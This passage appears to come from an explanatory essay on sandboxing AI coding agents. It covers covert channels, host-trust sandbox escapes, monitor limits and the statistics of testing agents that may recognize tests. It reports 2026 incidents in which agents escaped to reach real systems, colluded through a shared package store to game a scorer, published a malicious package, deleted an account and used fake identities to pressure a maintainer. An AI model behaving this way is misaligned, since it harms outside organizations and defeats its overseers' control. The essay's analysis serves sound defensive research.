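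This design has its own drawback, which is that showing people a prediction can make it wrong. They demonstrated this by training a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions stayed hidden, but when investors and customers could see a prediction, their reactions changed the company's profit. A coding agent couldn't work under this arrangement, because its commands take effect long before the job is finished. The design also addresses only the oracle's motives, so it would not stop prompt injection or mistakes.

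### How much a code change could carry

Suppose an agent returns a change of 10,000 lines, averaging 40 characters each. At one byte (8 bits) per character, the change takes up 10,000 × 40 × 8 = 3.2 million bits, the size of about two million three-way answers.

This is an upper limit on what the agent could hide in the change. The real figure would be much lower, because the code has to work, and the programming language and the task determine most of the characters. But if each line left the agent one free choice between two equally good options, such as two variable names, the agent could still hide 10,000 bits without affecting what the program does. That is as much information as 6,300 three-way answers, and enough for 39 encryption keys of 256 bits each.

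People could easily remove some of this hidden capacity. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* suggests adding noise to an AI's output to destroy hidden messages, and a program that automatically renames variables and reformats code would have a similar effect. That program would not remove a security flaw, such as a single changed character that might let strangers log in, because renaming and reformatting don't change what the code does.

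With the three-answer oracle, the keepers can consider every possible answer before they ask the question, but they can't do this for a 10,000-line change. Extracting the same code through two million tiny questions wouldn't help much, because the code could still have the same flaws.

### The openings of a coding agent

*SideKernel* (2026), a design for running coding agents in small virtual machines on a Mac, distinguishes a sandbox's boundary with its host from its boundary with other machines. The first is meant to protect the user's computer from the agent, and the second is meant to prevent data leaks and stop the agent from attacking others. A sandbox can be strong at one boundary and weak at the other, and a coding agent needs openings in both.

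| Opening | What a careless agent could do | What a hijacked or hostile agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Code that people later run outside the sandbox | Write a bug that deletes data | Hide a back door in the program |
| Files that trusted programs on the host read | Write a faulty start-up task that damages other files | Get a trusted program to run its commands outside the sandbox |
| Permitted addresses that accept uploads | Publish a private file by mistake | Send secrets to an outsider's account |
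| Credentials with wide powers | Delete the wrong database | Copy the database or lock out its owner |
| Services that several agents share | Store a broken package that other agents use | Pass messages or planted instructions to other agents |

None of these dangers requires a hostile agent. Carelessness can cause most accidental damage, and an outsider can use prompt injection to direct an agent to commit theft or sabotage. A hostile agent would not need that direction, and might wait for a better opportunity.

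**Code that people run.** A developer can catch a problem by reviewing a change before running it. But Ghosh notes that a change can include automated jobs that run when a developer next uploads the project. Those jobs run on other machines, so a harmful one could do damage before anyone has looked at it.

Building a program can also leak protected information to the agent. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) considers a research project whose owners want an agent to work on the code without seeing certain files. The compiler, which turns source code into a working program, has to read those files, and the agent has to see the compiler's error messages. If the agent can also edit the build instructions, it can make the build print a protected file. The owners can prevent this by locking the build instructions, but then the agent can't repair a broken build.

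Files other than Git hooks can cause commands to run outside the sandbox when trusted programs read them. Code editors and their add-ons, for example, routinely read a project's settings, look for programs in its folders and run start-up tasks, usually with all the user's permissions.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports seven weaknesses affecting Cursor, Codex and two Google products, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe, rather than break through the sandbox itself.

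They trace the weaknesses to four causes. Some sandboxes blocked only a list of known dangers, so anything missing from the list got through. Some project settings worked as code, but the sandbox treated them as ordinary files. One product approved commands by name, without checking whether the options could make a harmless-looking command do something else. Finally, some agents could reach a powerful service on the host and use it to do what the sandbox prevented them from doing directly.

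The makers fixed five of the seven weaknesses. Google downgraded the two in Antigravity, as The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* also reported. Google reasoned that an attacker would have to trick the user or rely on the user trusting a project with planted instructions. The second condition seems a weak reason to downgrade the weaknesses, because developers often open other people's projects, and protecting them from planted instructions is one of a sandbox's main purposes.

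Cohen and colleagues work for Pillar Security, which sells a product that monitors these handoffs and so benefits if customers find them alarming. Their study doesn't show how often real attackers use such weaknesses, but the makers' fixes confirm that most of the weaknesses were real. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, treats them as a separate kind of failure, a "host-trust handoff", because a better barrier around the agent's own commands would not have prevented them.

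If a developer lets an agent reach a code-hosting site to download a library, the agent may also be able to upload secrets there. A domain filter can't prevent this, because the developer's account and an attacker's are on the same domain.

Anthropic warns that Claude Code's network filter may not correctly identify the server a program is contacting. The filter relies on the name the program gives, so a program might name a permitted site while connecting to another. Ghosh's design checks for this mismatch but doesn't assess the data sent to permitted servers. Some permitted servers also fetch material from elsewhere on request, and could pass the project's data to one that isn't permitted.

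A credential with broad permissions is dangerous even if it never leaves the sandbox, as the PocketOS database loss illustrates. An agent may also have credentials that nobody meant to give it. For example, Claude Code's sandboxed commands inherit any credentials stored in the settings of the program that started them, unless the user tells Claude Code to remove them.

Companies often give their agents a common store of software packages so that each one doesn't have to download its own. If agents can write to the store, it also connects sandboxes that are otherwise separate. OpenAI's agents used one such store to exchange messages, and the company called it "an unintended message board". Agents don't have to be hostile to do this, since sharing notes may help them finish their tasks. But it creates the problem of the two 5-bit oracles on a much larger scale, because a company that checks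 each agent separately may miss what several are doing together.

### Radio signals and Faraday cages

Older writing on AI boxes gave a lot of attention to physical side channels, such as Yampolskiy's example of a cooling fan used to send Morse code. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* mentions speculation that an AI might turn ordinary computer parts into a radio, but treats flaws in isolation software as a more pressing concern.

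Security researchers have shown that physical channels can carry data out of air-gapped computers, which have no network connection. *POWER-SUPPLaY* (2020) describes software that makes a computer's power supply emit sound for a nearby device to pick up. The software sent up to 40 bits a second to a receiver up to a meter away. One of the test computers managed 5 bits a second at six meters, with at most 1.2% of the bits wrong.

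Sending the 3.2-million-bit code change would take about 22 hours at 40 bits a second and more than a week at 5 bits a second. An ordinary 10-megabit internet connection would carry it in about a third of a second. The developer would normally accept the change anyway, so no secret signal would be needed.

Even a slow physical channel can leak a small secret. At 5 bits a second, a 256-bit encryption key would take less than a minute. The stronger reason to worry less about these channels is that the signal has to be deliberate and an accomplice needs a receiver within range. A careless agent therefore can't leak anything this way. An outsider who has hijacked an agent with internet access would find it far easier to send the data through a permitted website.

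A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks electromagnetic waves, would stop many of these signals. *ODINI* (2018) says that such shielding defeats most covert channels from air-gapped computers, but shows that magnetic fields can get through. *PIXHELL Attack* (2024) says that magnetic channels usually have "limited bit rates". Shielding is expensive, and *COVID-bit* (2022) calls it impractical on a large scale. That paper also lists a cheaper precaution, which is to ban phones and other recording devices from the area around the computer.

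These measures make sense for an isolated machine that holds a valuable secret, once its operators have closed the wider channels. A Faraday cage would add almost nothing for a coding agent that can upload files to a public website, because it would either leave the agent's network cable connected or cut the agent off from services it needs.

### What it costs to narrow the openings

The practical reply to the openings objection is to accept some openings and limit what can pass through them. The usual methods are least privilege, short-lived credentials and review of the agent's output.

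Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) applies this strictly. The agent can't read even its own project folder directly, and has to request every file from a separate program, called a broker. The broker can refuse a request for a sensitive file and record that the agent made it. Direct access would be faster, but the broker would have no record of what the agent read. The operator also has to decide in advance which tools the agent may use, so an unusual task may fail until someone grants another tool.

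Strict limits can also push people to create exceptions. Docker, which many developers use to run containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic tells users to list it among the commands that run outside it. An organization can stop its developers from adding permitted domains, but not from adding commands to this list. A developer with a deadline might exempt a whole tool to fix one error, and the agent could then use all of that tool's functions outside the sandbox.

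Short-lived credentials give a thief less time to use a stolen key, an hour instead of a year, for example. This helps most when the key goes unused for a while after the theft, such as when the thief sells it first. It helps much less against an automated attack that uses the key within seconds, or against an agent that deletes the wrong database while the key is still valid. Long jobs may also fail when a key expires, and any system that renews keys automatically needs protection too.

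Ghosh's design keeps the real key outside the sandbox, as Claude Code on the web does with its GitHub token, so an attacker can't steal the key from the agent. But the agent can still use the key on approved servers, so a key that can delete a database remains dangerous. The design also leaves common types of credential file out of the agent's copy of the project, which may break tests that need those files.

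Reviewing the output is the only one of these methods that can catch a harmful change the agent was allowed to make. In Tracekit Box, the agent works on a copy, and its changes reach the real project only after a separate program has approved each file. Sensitive files need explicit consent. The system also keeps a signed record of these decisions, though Ghosh notes that an intact record does not prove the work was correct or harmless. All 13 end-to-end checks Ghosh reports passed, but they test whether the system works as designed, not whether a reviewer would notice a well-hidden flaw.

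Careful review could cancel out much of the time an agent saves. At ten seconds a line, a person would need almost 28 hours to read a 10,000-line change. Reviewers with that much to read are likely to skim, as users do with permission prompts. Network requests pose a similar problem. Tracekit Box holds a connection to an unlisted server for up to two minutes while a person decides, but it allows each sandbox up to 30 new requests a minute, far more than anyone could consider properly.

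Smaller tasks make review more realistic. At the same ten seconds a line, a ten-line repair takes less than two minutes to read, and at 40 characters a line it contains at most 3,200 bits. The reviewer can also compare it with the one problem it was meant to fix. The developer, however, has to divide large jobs into pieces, wait for each review, and still check that the pieces are safe together.

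## Can anyone prove or test that a sandbox will hold?

No program can correctly predict, for every other program, whether it will do harm. But people can prove that a sandbox will block particular actions if certain assumptions about its hardware, software and settings hold. Tests can check some of those assumptions, but it takes millions of runs without an escape to show that escapes are very rare. Those runs are much weaker evidence if the agent can recognize a test.

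Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues formalized mathematically the objection that nobody can show in advance that a box will hold in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They argue that total containment is impossible in principle because of limits on what any computer can work out.

### The halting argument

Some programs finish and others run forever. If a program finishes, anyone who waits long enough will see it happen. If it is still running after an hour, it might finish in the next minute or never. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can say correctly, for every program and every input, whether it will finish. This is the halting problem, and Alfonseca and colleagues use it as follows:

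1. Suppose somebody has written a program called Harm. Given any program *R* and input *D*, Harm always finishes and correctly reports whether running *R* on *D* would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*, and build a new program called HaltHarm. It runs *T* on *I* in isolation, so *T* can't affect anything outside. If *T* finishes, HaltHarm then does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm therefore harms people if *T* finishes, and harms nobody if *T* runs forever.
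4. Give HaltHarm to Harm. The answer also reveals whether *T* finishes.
5. This would work for every *T* and *I*, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can do that, so Harm can't exist.

"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" assumes that a superintelligence could run any program and would have at least one harmful action available. A controller that lets it act only when it will do no harm would need a program like Harm, which decides whether running any given program would harm people. The paper argues that no such program can exist and concludes that such a controller is therefore impossible.

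The proof is sound, but it doesn't depend on superintelligence. A beginner could write HaltHarm in a few lines, so the same limit applies to ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are confident in them "for all practical purposes". They doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it is based on what a superintelligence might be able to do, not on the theorem.

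The title also relies on a strict meaning of "contained", which requires the controller to stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A box that blocked everything would therefore not meet this definition. Sandbox builders, however, can accept a controller that sometimes refuses harmless actions.

### Refusing without predicting

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program whose safety nobody can currently determine. The program checks the even numbers above 2 in order and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which remains unproven, is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10^18, but there could be a larger one.

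If a program has no permission to open the safe, the operating system refuses the request whenever it comes, so the sandbox doesn't have to solve Goldbach's conjecture to keep the safe closed. File and network limits work this way. The halting argument doesn't apply to them because enforcing them doesn't require predicting what the program will do.

A checker can also reject every program that it can't prove safe. The Linux kernel does this with small extension programs, accepting only those that pass a built-in verifier. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that never approves an unsafe program must fail to approve infinitely many safe ones. Failing to approve safe programs makes a checker less useful but no less safe.

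Real computers have limited memory, so a program must eventually either finish or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. A checker could therefore, in principle, work out what any such program will do. This helps very little in practice, because even 100 bits of memory have about 10^30 possible states.

A limit on how long the program can run also makes the question answerable, but not always quickly. A program could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted, so any checker that answered well before the time limit would be wrong about that program. A checker that is always right must therefore sometimes take about as long as running the program, so the operator might as well run the program in a sandbox and block the forbidden action.

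Programs like this seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test that watched only the first 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones, while a 128-step test missed none at any program length. But when he built a program to defeat each of eight checkers, every checker that stopped before the full time limit failed to catch it. Random programs are not realistic agent code, but the contrast suggests that short tests are much better at catching routine mistakes than deliberate attacks.

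### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) asked which rules a monitor can guarantee if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. Agent sandboxes usually refuse the step and let the agent continue, but Schneider considers this difference immaterial.

He showed that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. A violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps, and nothing the program does later can undo it. The rule must also be checkable from a single run, because the monitor has no information about what the program would have done in other circumstances.

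One of his examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. It allows everything before the first read and blocks every attempt to send afterwards. It doesn't have to check why the program read the file or what the message contains. The table applies his test to this rule and four others.

| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it exactly? | Reason |
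|---|---|---|
| Never write outside the project folder | Yes | Each forbidden write is a step that the monitor can refuse |
| Never send a message after reading a file | Yes | The monitor can remember whether the program has read a file |
| Never let a secret influence the output | No | It depends on what the output would have been with a different secret |
| Give every user a turn eventually | No | However long a user has waited, the turn could still come |
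| Never keep a user waiting more than 60 seconds | No | The monitor can stop the program but not the clock |

"Do no harm" is hard for a monitor to enforce, even though it resembles a safety property, which says that some bad thing must never happen. A monitor checks operations, such as writing to a file, and harm is usually a consequence of an operation. Code that is harmless in a game might be deadly in a medical device. The harm may also come months later on another computer, where the monitor can't stop it. Judging whether an action did harm can require knowing what would have happened without it, which is the same difficulty as with secrets. Stopping a program can itself do harm, for example if it is halfway through moving a hospital's records.

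A sandbox therefore enforces a substitute for "do no harm". Schneider notes that a monitor can sometimes enforce a stricter rule in place of the intended one, although this blocks some acceptable behavior. A file limit blocks some harmless actions too, but it isn't a stricter version of "do no harm" because it still lets an agent do damage inside its project folder.

Some rules for agents also depend on a judgment that software can get wrong. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) extends Schneider's question to agents that use tools, and gives the example of a rule about messages that contain personal information. Any judge that decides whether a message contains personal information can be wrong, and a monitor that relies on the judge will repeat its mistakes.

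Even a precise rule can fail if the person who writes it overlooks a way of breaking it. Schneider points out that there may be many ways to send a message, some hidden deep in the system, and the rule has to cover them all. *Tether* (2026), a design for a program that monitors agents, includes a rule against uploading copies of a certain file. If the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, the rule applies to specific actions. If the agent has a general command line, the monitor receives each command only as a string of text, and the rule is only approximate.

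Schneider's monitor must also see every relevant step, be safe from tampering and be able to stop the program. Most of the weaknesses that Pillar Security's researchers found in coding agents violated the first condition, because the harmful step happened outside the sandbox.

### What proofs cover and what they assume

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes a gate between the model and its tools. The model chooses from a fixed list of actions, and a separate program with no language model in it decides whether to allow each one. The paper proves that if the gate works correctly and every action passes through it, nothing the model writes can cause an action that the gate denies.

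The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, so most of the work is in making those assumptions true. The paper also describes the result as a guarantee about authorization, not about the model's behavior. If the gate lets an agent change a project's code, the agent can still add a security flaw.

Developers can strengthen one of these assumptions by proving that the enforcing software is correct. The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code matches a mathematical specification. The halting problem doesn't prevent this, because the proof covers one program that its developers designed to be verifiable. A proof like this can rule out many of the kernel flaws that agents used in SandboxEscapeBench.

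The proof still assumes that the hardware works as described and that the specification contains the protections people need. It can't prevent an administrator from sharing the wrong folder or a user from approving a dangerous command. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor normally run on much larger operating systems that have no comparable proof.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose building guarantees into the AI system itself. They accept that nobody can check every possible AI, but argue that developers can assemble a safe one from parts with proven properties. In one design, a "judge" program examines each output and replaces any it rejects with an acceptable default. This works if the model always finishes running and somebody can write a reliable judge. They consider writing the judge the main difficulty.

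Melo and colleagues also explain that agents are harder to check than single answers because an agent runs its model in a loop that may never end, and a judge that approves each output separately gives no guarantee about the whole sequence. They suggest forcing the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. The whole run could then be checked in principle, though checking it could still take far too long.

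### A box that removes the reason to leave

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses a physical box to take away an AI's reason to escape. Its theoretical agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives it rewards. BoMAI tries to maximize only the rewards in the current session. Opening the door ends the session and sets any remaining rewards to zero.

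BoMAI's rewards for a session are fixed before it could affect the outside world. Gaining power outside the room therefore would not help it, so Omohundro's argument that most goals favor gaining resources would not apply.

This reasoning depends on the room being isolated. With an internet connection, BoMAI could change something outside during a session, and that change could then affect the room and increase its reward. The proposed room is a glass box inside two concrete shells, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the shells. If the pressure rises in either gap, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure with the operator inside. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter think a nation or a large company could afford to build it.

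The room alone isn't enough, because BoMAI has to learn how its rewards work and might wrongly come to believe that outside events affect them. The design therefore penalizes models of the world that need a lot of memory during a session. The safety theorem is that, with a severe enough penalty, BoMAI will almost certainly abandon such beliefs eventually. The theorem gives no date for this, and the case for safety before then is informal.

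The theorem also assumes that modeling the outside world takes extra memory. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter support this assumption with a comparison of AI programs in ten simple simulated environments, which they call preliminary. Nobody could run BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world.

Even if everything worked, the operator would eventually leave the room with BoMAI's answer, which could be wrong and do harm. A coding agent could not use this design, since it has to change files and contact servers while it is working.

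### What a clean test record shows

Testing can reveal mistakes that a proof leaves out, such as a wrongly shared folder, but ruling out rare escapes takes many runs. If *n* independent runs produce no escapes, the 95% upper bound on *p*, the chance of an escape in each run, is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. This bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of *n* clean runs, (1 − *p*)^*n*, equals 0.05. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

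After 1,000 clean runs, the escape rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 3,000 escapes in a million runs. At that rate, there would be a 95% chance of at least one escape in the next 1,000 runs. This is a pessimistic estimate. A tester who began by treating every possible escape rate as equally likely would put the chance of an escape in those runs at about 50%.

To show with the same confidence that escapes happen on average no more than once in a million runs, a company would need about three million runs without an escape. At a dollar each, roughly what many of the cheaper SandboxEscapeBench trials cost, those runs would cost $3 million. The company would also have to start again whenever it changed the model or the sandbox in a way that might affect the result.

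Test runs have to be varied as well as numerous, because repeating one task a thousand times shows little about other tasks. Runs in a correctly configured sandbox, however many there are, also show nothing about whether a misconfigured one will hold.

Testers can learn more by measuring *a*, the chance that the agent tries to escape, separately from *s*, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose an agent fails in all 1,000 runs in which testers tell it to escape, and makes no attempt in 1,000 ordinary runs. The upper bounds on *s* and *a* are then each about 0.3%, and multiplying them gives about 9 escapes in a million runs instead of 3,000. (The confidence that both bounds hold is at least 90%, not 95%.)

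That calculation assumes that an agent acting on its own succeeds no more often than one that testers have told to escape. This assumption could be too optimistic if agents mostly try to escape after noticing an opening. Prompt injection could also make *a* much higher than in the tests, so an operator who expects attacks should rely mainly on the bound for *s*.

### When the agent can recognize a test

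The 3/*n* rule assumes that an agent behaves the same in tests as in real use. Melo and colleagues write that a large model could theoretically do what its developers want during training and switch to another goal afterwards. Similarly, an agent that recognized tests might try to escape only when it believed nobody was testing it.

Suppose the agent recognizes a share *q* of its tests and never tries to escape in those, but behaves in the others as it would in real use. Then only the unrecognized tests provide evidence about real use, so the upper bound becomes about 3/(*n*(1 − *q*)). The table shows this bound after 1,000 clean runs.

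| Share of tests the agent recognizes | Upper bound on escapes in a million real runs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 |
| 50% | 6,000 |
| 90% | 30,000 |
| 99% | 300,000 |
| 100% | No useful bound |

More tests of the same kind would help an operator if the agent recognized half of them as tests, but not if it recognized them all. The agent could notice that a project has invented customers, very few files or an unusually convenient password. It could also notice that the project is disconnected from real systems, which testers often do so that an escape can't hurt anyone. A more realistic test removes some of these clues but can also make an escape more dangerous.

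An agent doesn't have to be hostile to behave differently in a test than in real work. It might be more careful when a task looks like a test. It might also take more risks because it thinks nothing in the test is real, in which case the test would overstate the danger. Test results carry over best if the agent can't tell tests from real work. An agent that suspected every real job of being a test would behave equally well in both.

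Developers could estimate *q* by giving a model a mixture of test tasks and real ones and asking it to tell them apart. They would have to repeat this for each new model, and a model could hide its awareness by giving wrong answers on purpose. Telling the agent to escape avoids some of the problem because the test is no longer hidden, but the agent could still fail deliberately.

Operators can also test the sandbox without the agent. A short script can try to write to each protected folder, read each secret file and contact a server that is not on the allowlist. The script can't recognize a test and change its behavior, as an agent might, and the operating system should apply the same limits to it as to the agent's commands. If every attempt fails, the operator knows that the sandbox blocks those routes, but the agent might find one that the script didn't try.

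## What did the sandbox failures of 2026 show about causes and motives?

Most of the agents that went out of bounds in 2026 were trying to complete a task or pass a test. Some exploited software flaws, some used an internet connection that people had left open by mistake, and others misused access their testers had given them on purpose. Investigators found little sign of agents that wanted freedom for its own sake. But many agents recognized that they were out of bounds and carried on, so routine mistakes don't explain the failures either.

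### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string, the "flag". OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

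The agents had no direct internet connection. They installed software from a package store inside OpenAI's network, and the store could fetch material from outside. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents found a previously unknown flaw in the store and used it to reach the internet. There they found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face. Between July 11 and 13, they ran commands on 41 of the company's production workers (the programs that process datasets), downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a group of servers.

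OpenAI had confined its agents much more tightly than the store they depended on, which went against Lampson's rule about the programs that a confined program calls. OpenAI's other barriers slowed the agents down. On July 9, one agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, but OpenAI's network controls kept it off the internet until it found a way through the store. OpenAI has since removed the store from this research environment and required all work there to run in small virtual machines.

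The break-in followed two months of warnings. On May 8, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open without internet access. It attacked the package store to get online, and failed. By May 26, other agents had succeeded. Agents took administrator control of the store on June 26, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI shut the store down on July 5, after heavy traffic from the agents crashed it. It then fixed the flaws it had found and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. A day later, agents got back online through a different flaw.

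Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. It did not find evidence linking its agents to the breach until July 20, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach.

OpenAI also let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning. Two work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package store, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents needed only the permissions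 for installing packages to send messages.

The reports give different start dates because they count from different events. Wijk and colleagues begin with the test runs that OpenAI launched on July 7, and OpenAI begins with the agents' internet access on July 8. The first action that Hugging Face recovered is from July 9, according to Dubach, who summarized the company's report on his personal site. All three accounts date the agents' entry into Hugging Face's production systems to July 11 and the end of the attack to July 13.

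Agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems after that. On July 19, they used a recently published Linux kernel flaw to break out of a container, then gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. SandboxEscapeBench includes published kernel flaws among the weaknesses it tests, but here nobody had told the agents to escape.

### An open connection at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own hacking tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude had reached the internet and broken into the real systems of three organizations. All six runs used test environments from Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity evaluations. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and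 Irregular had left the connection open. Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins.

In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. After failing to find it, the model discovered a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and took data from the real company's systems. In one run, it also deleted a user's account.

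Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials leaked from that system to get into the company's database. In the remaining run, a research prototype scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

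Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, in January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also broke into another organization's machine and read one person's private information. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

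Checking the network in advance with a short script could have prevented all four incidents.

Meta and Google also had cases at Irregular, and Meta said its own was not a sandbox escape. Anthropic made a similar point in July, saying Claude had not deliberately tried to escape its test environment. People may reasonably reserve the word "escape" for an agent that breaks through a barrier or intends to get out. Under the broader definition used here, Anthropic's cases count because Claude reached systems that the sandbox should have kept out of reach. Meta's would count too if its testers had intended to keep the agent away from what it reached.

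### When the internet access was deliberate

On July 28, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test of hacking skills. It examined 122 runs and found that in 10 of them, agents had acted against real people or organizations without permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

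To see what these agents could do, AISI had turned off some of their safeguards and connected them to the internet, so they didn't have to get past anything to reach it. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI also acknowledged that it had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

In one case, agents tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that they created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The attempts failed. AISI knows of no resulting real-world harm, according to its technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes.

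The case adds to the evidence on persuasion because these agents tried it as a way of solving a technical problem, without instructions to persuade anyone. The models in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had such instructions.

### Sorting the failures by cause

According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), another failure occurred on September 20, when an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during a training run and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models.

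| Case | Cause | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July | Isolation circumvented, and a permitted channel misused for messages | Break-in at Hugging Face and the loss of private code and data |
| OpenAI's own systems, July 19 | Isolation circumvented | Agents' control of part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Misconfiguration | Break-ins at outside organizations, stolen credentials and a deleted account |
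| AISI's tests, July | A permitted channel misused and a person targeted | Failed attacks, with no known harm |
| OpenAI's training run, September 20 | Isolation circumvented | Contact with an outside chatbot |

Only the OpenAI cases clearly support the software objection, because agents defeated barriers that were in place. SandboxEscapeBench left open whether agents could exploit unpublished flaws, and in these cases they did. But those flaws were in a package store, which is much easier to overlook than a kernel or a hypervisor.

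Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes the company's incidents from AISI's because internet access was accidental in Anthropic's and intended in AISI's. Anthropic and Irregular needed to close an unintended connection. AISI wanted its agents to have internet access, so it would have needed narrower access, clearer instructions or someone watching closely enough to stop a run. Better isolation software would not have helped in either case.

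OpenAI's failure was also partly organizational. Its monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, and the staff who responded traced the activity to the test causing it but decided not to stop it.

### What the agents were trying to do

The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit either of the expected causes well. Writers on boxing expected an AI to have its own reasons to leave, such as Omohundro's drives, while sandbox makers mostly planned for mistakes and prompt injection.

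ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, which they had not planned. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They did not simply submit it, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they obtained the flag.

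According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so they could fool it. They hoped to find records of other test runs there. But OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were worried about, so the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the flag they already had.

OpenAI says instead that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Fortune (2026) gives a similar account and quotes a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues' explanation seems to fit the main attack better, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution and so had little reason to search for one. The search for solutions may explain some of the earlier activity. In both accounts, the agents wanted a passing score.

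Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they tended to help other agents. More than 90% of the 533 agents already using the message board took part. Some may have treated messages from other agents as instructions, which would make their behavior closer to a response to prompt injection.

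Task-driven circumvention is a better description of the attack as a whole. An agent knowingly bypasses a limit because it blocks the agent's task. This overlaps with Omohundro's argument, since the agents collected credentials and access as a means to something else. But he also expected AI systems to protect themselves, and some of these agents agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs so that others could learn about the scoring. Many of them thought they could no longer pass, so they had little to lose.

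Other evidence doesn't depend on what the agents wrote about their reasons. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%) had never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. An agent that wanted to escape for its own reasons would presumably try whether or not its task was possible. The comparison is imperfect because agents with impossible tasks also worked longer, which gave them more time to find the message board.

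OpenAI traces part of this behavior to training. When it reviewed the research model's training, it found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice website, but the site gave it no way to set the time. The agent took administrator control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. Setting a task that was impossible within the rules and rewarding the agent for completing it was enough to produce this result, without anyone giving the agent a desire for power.

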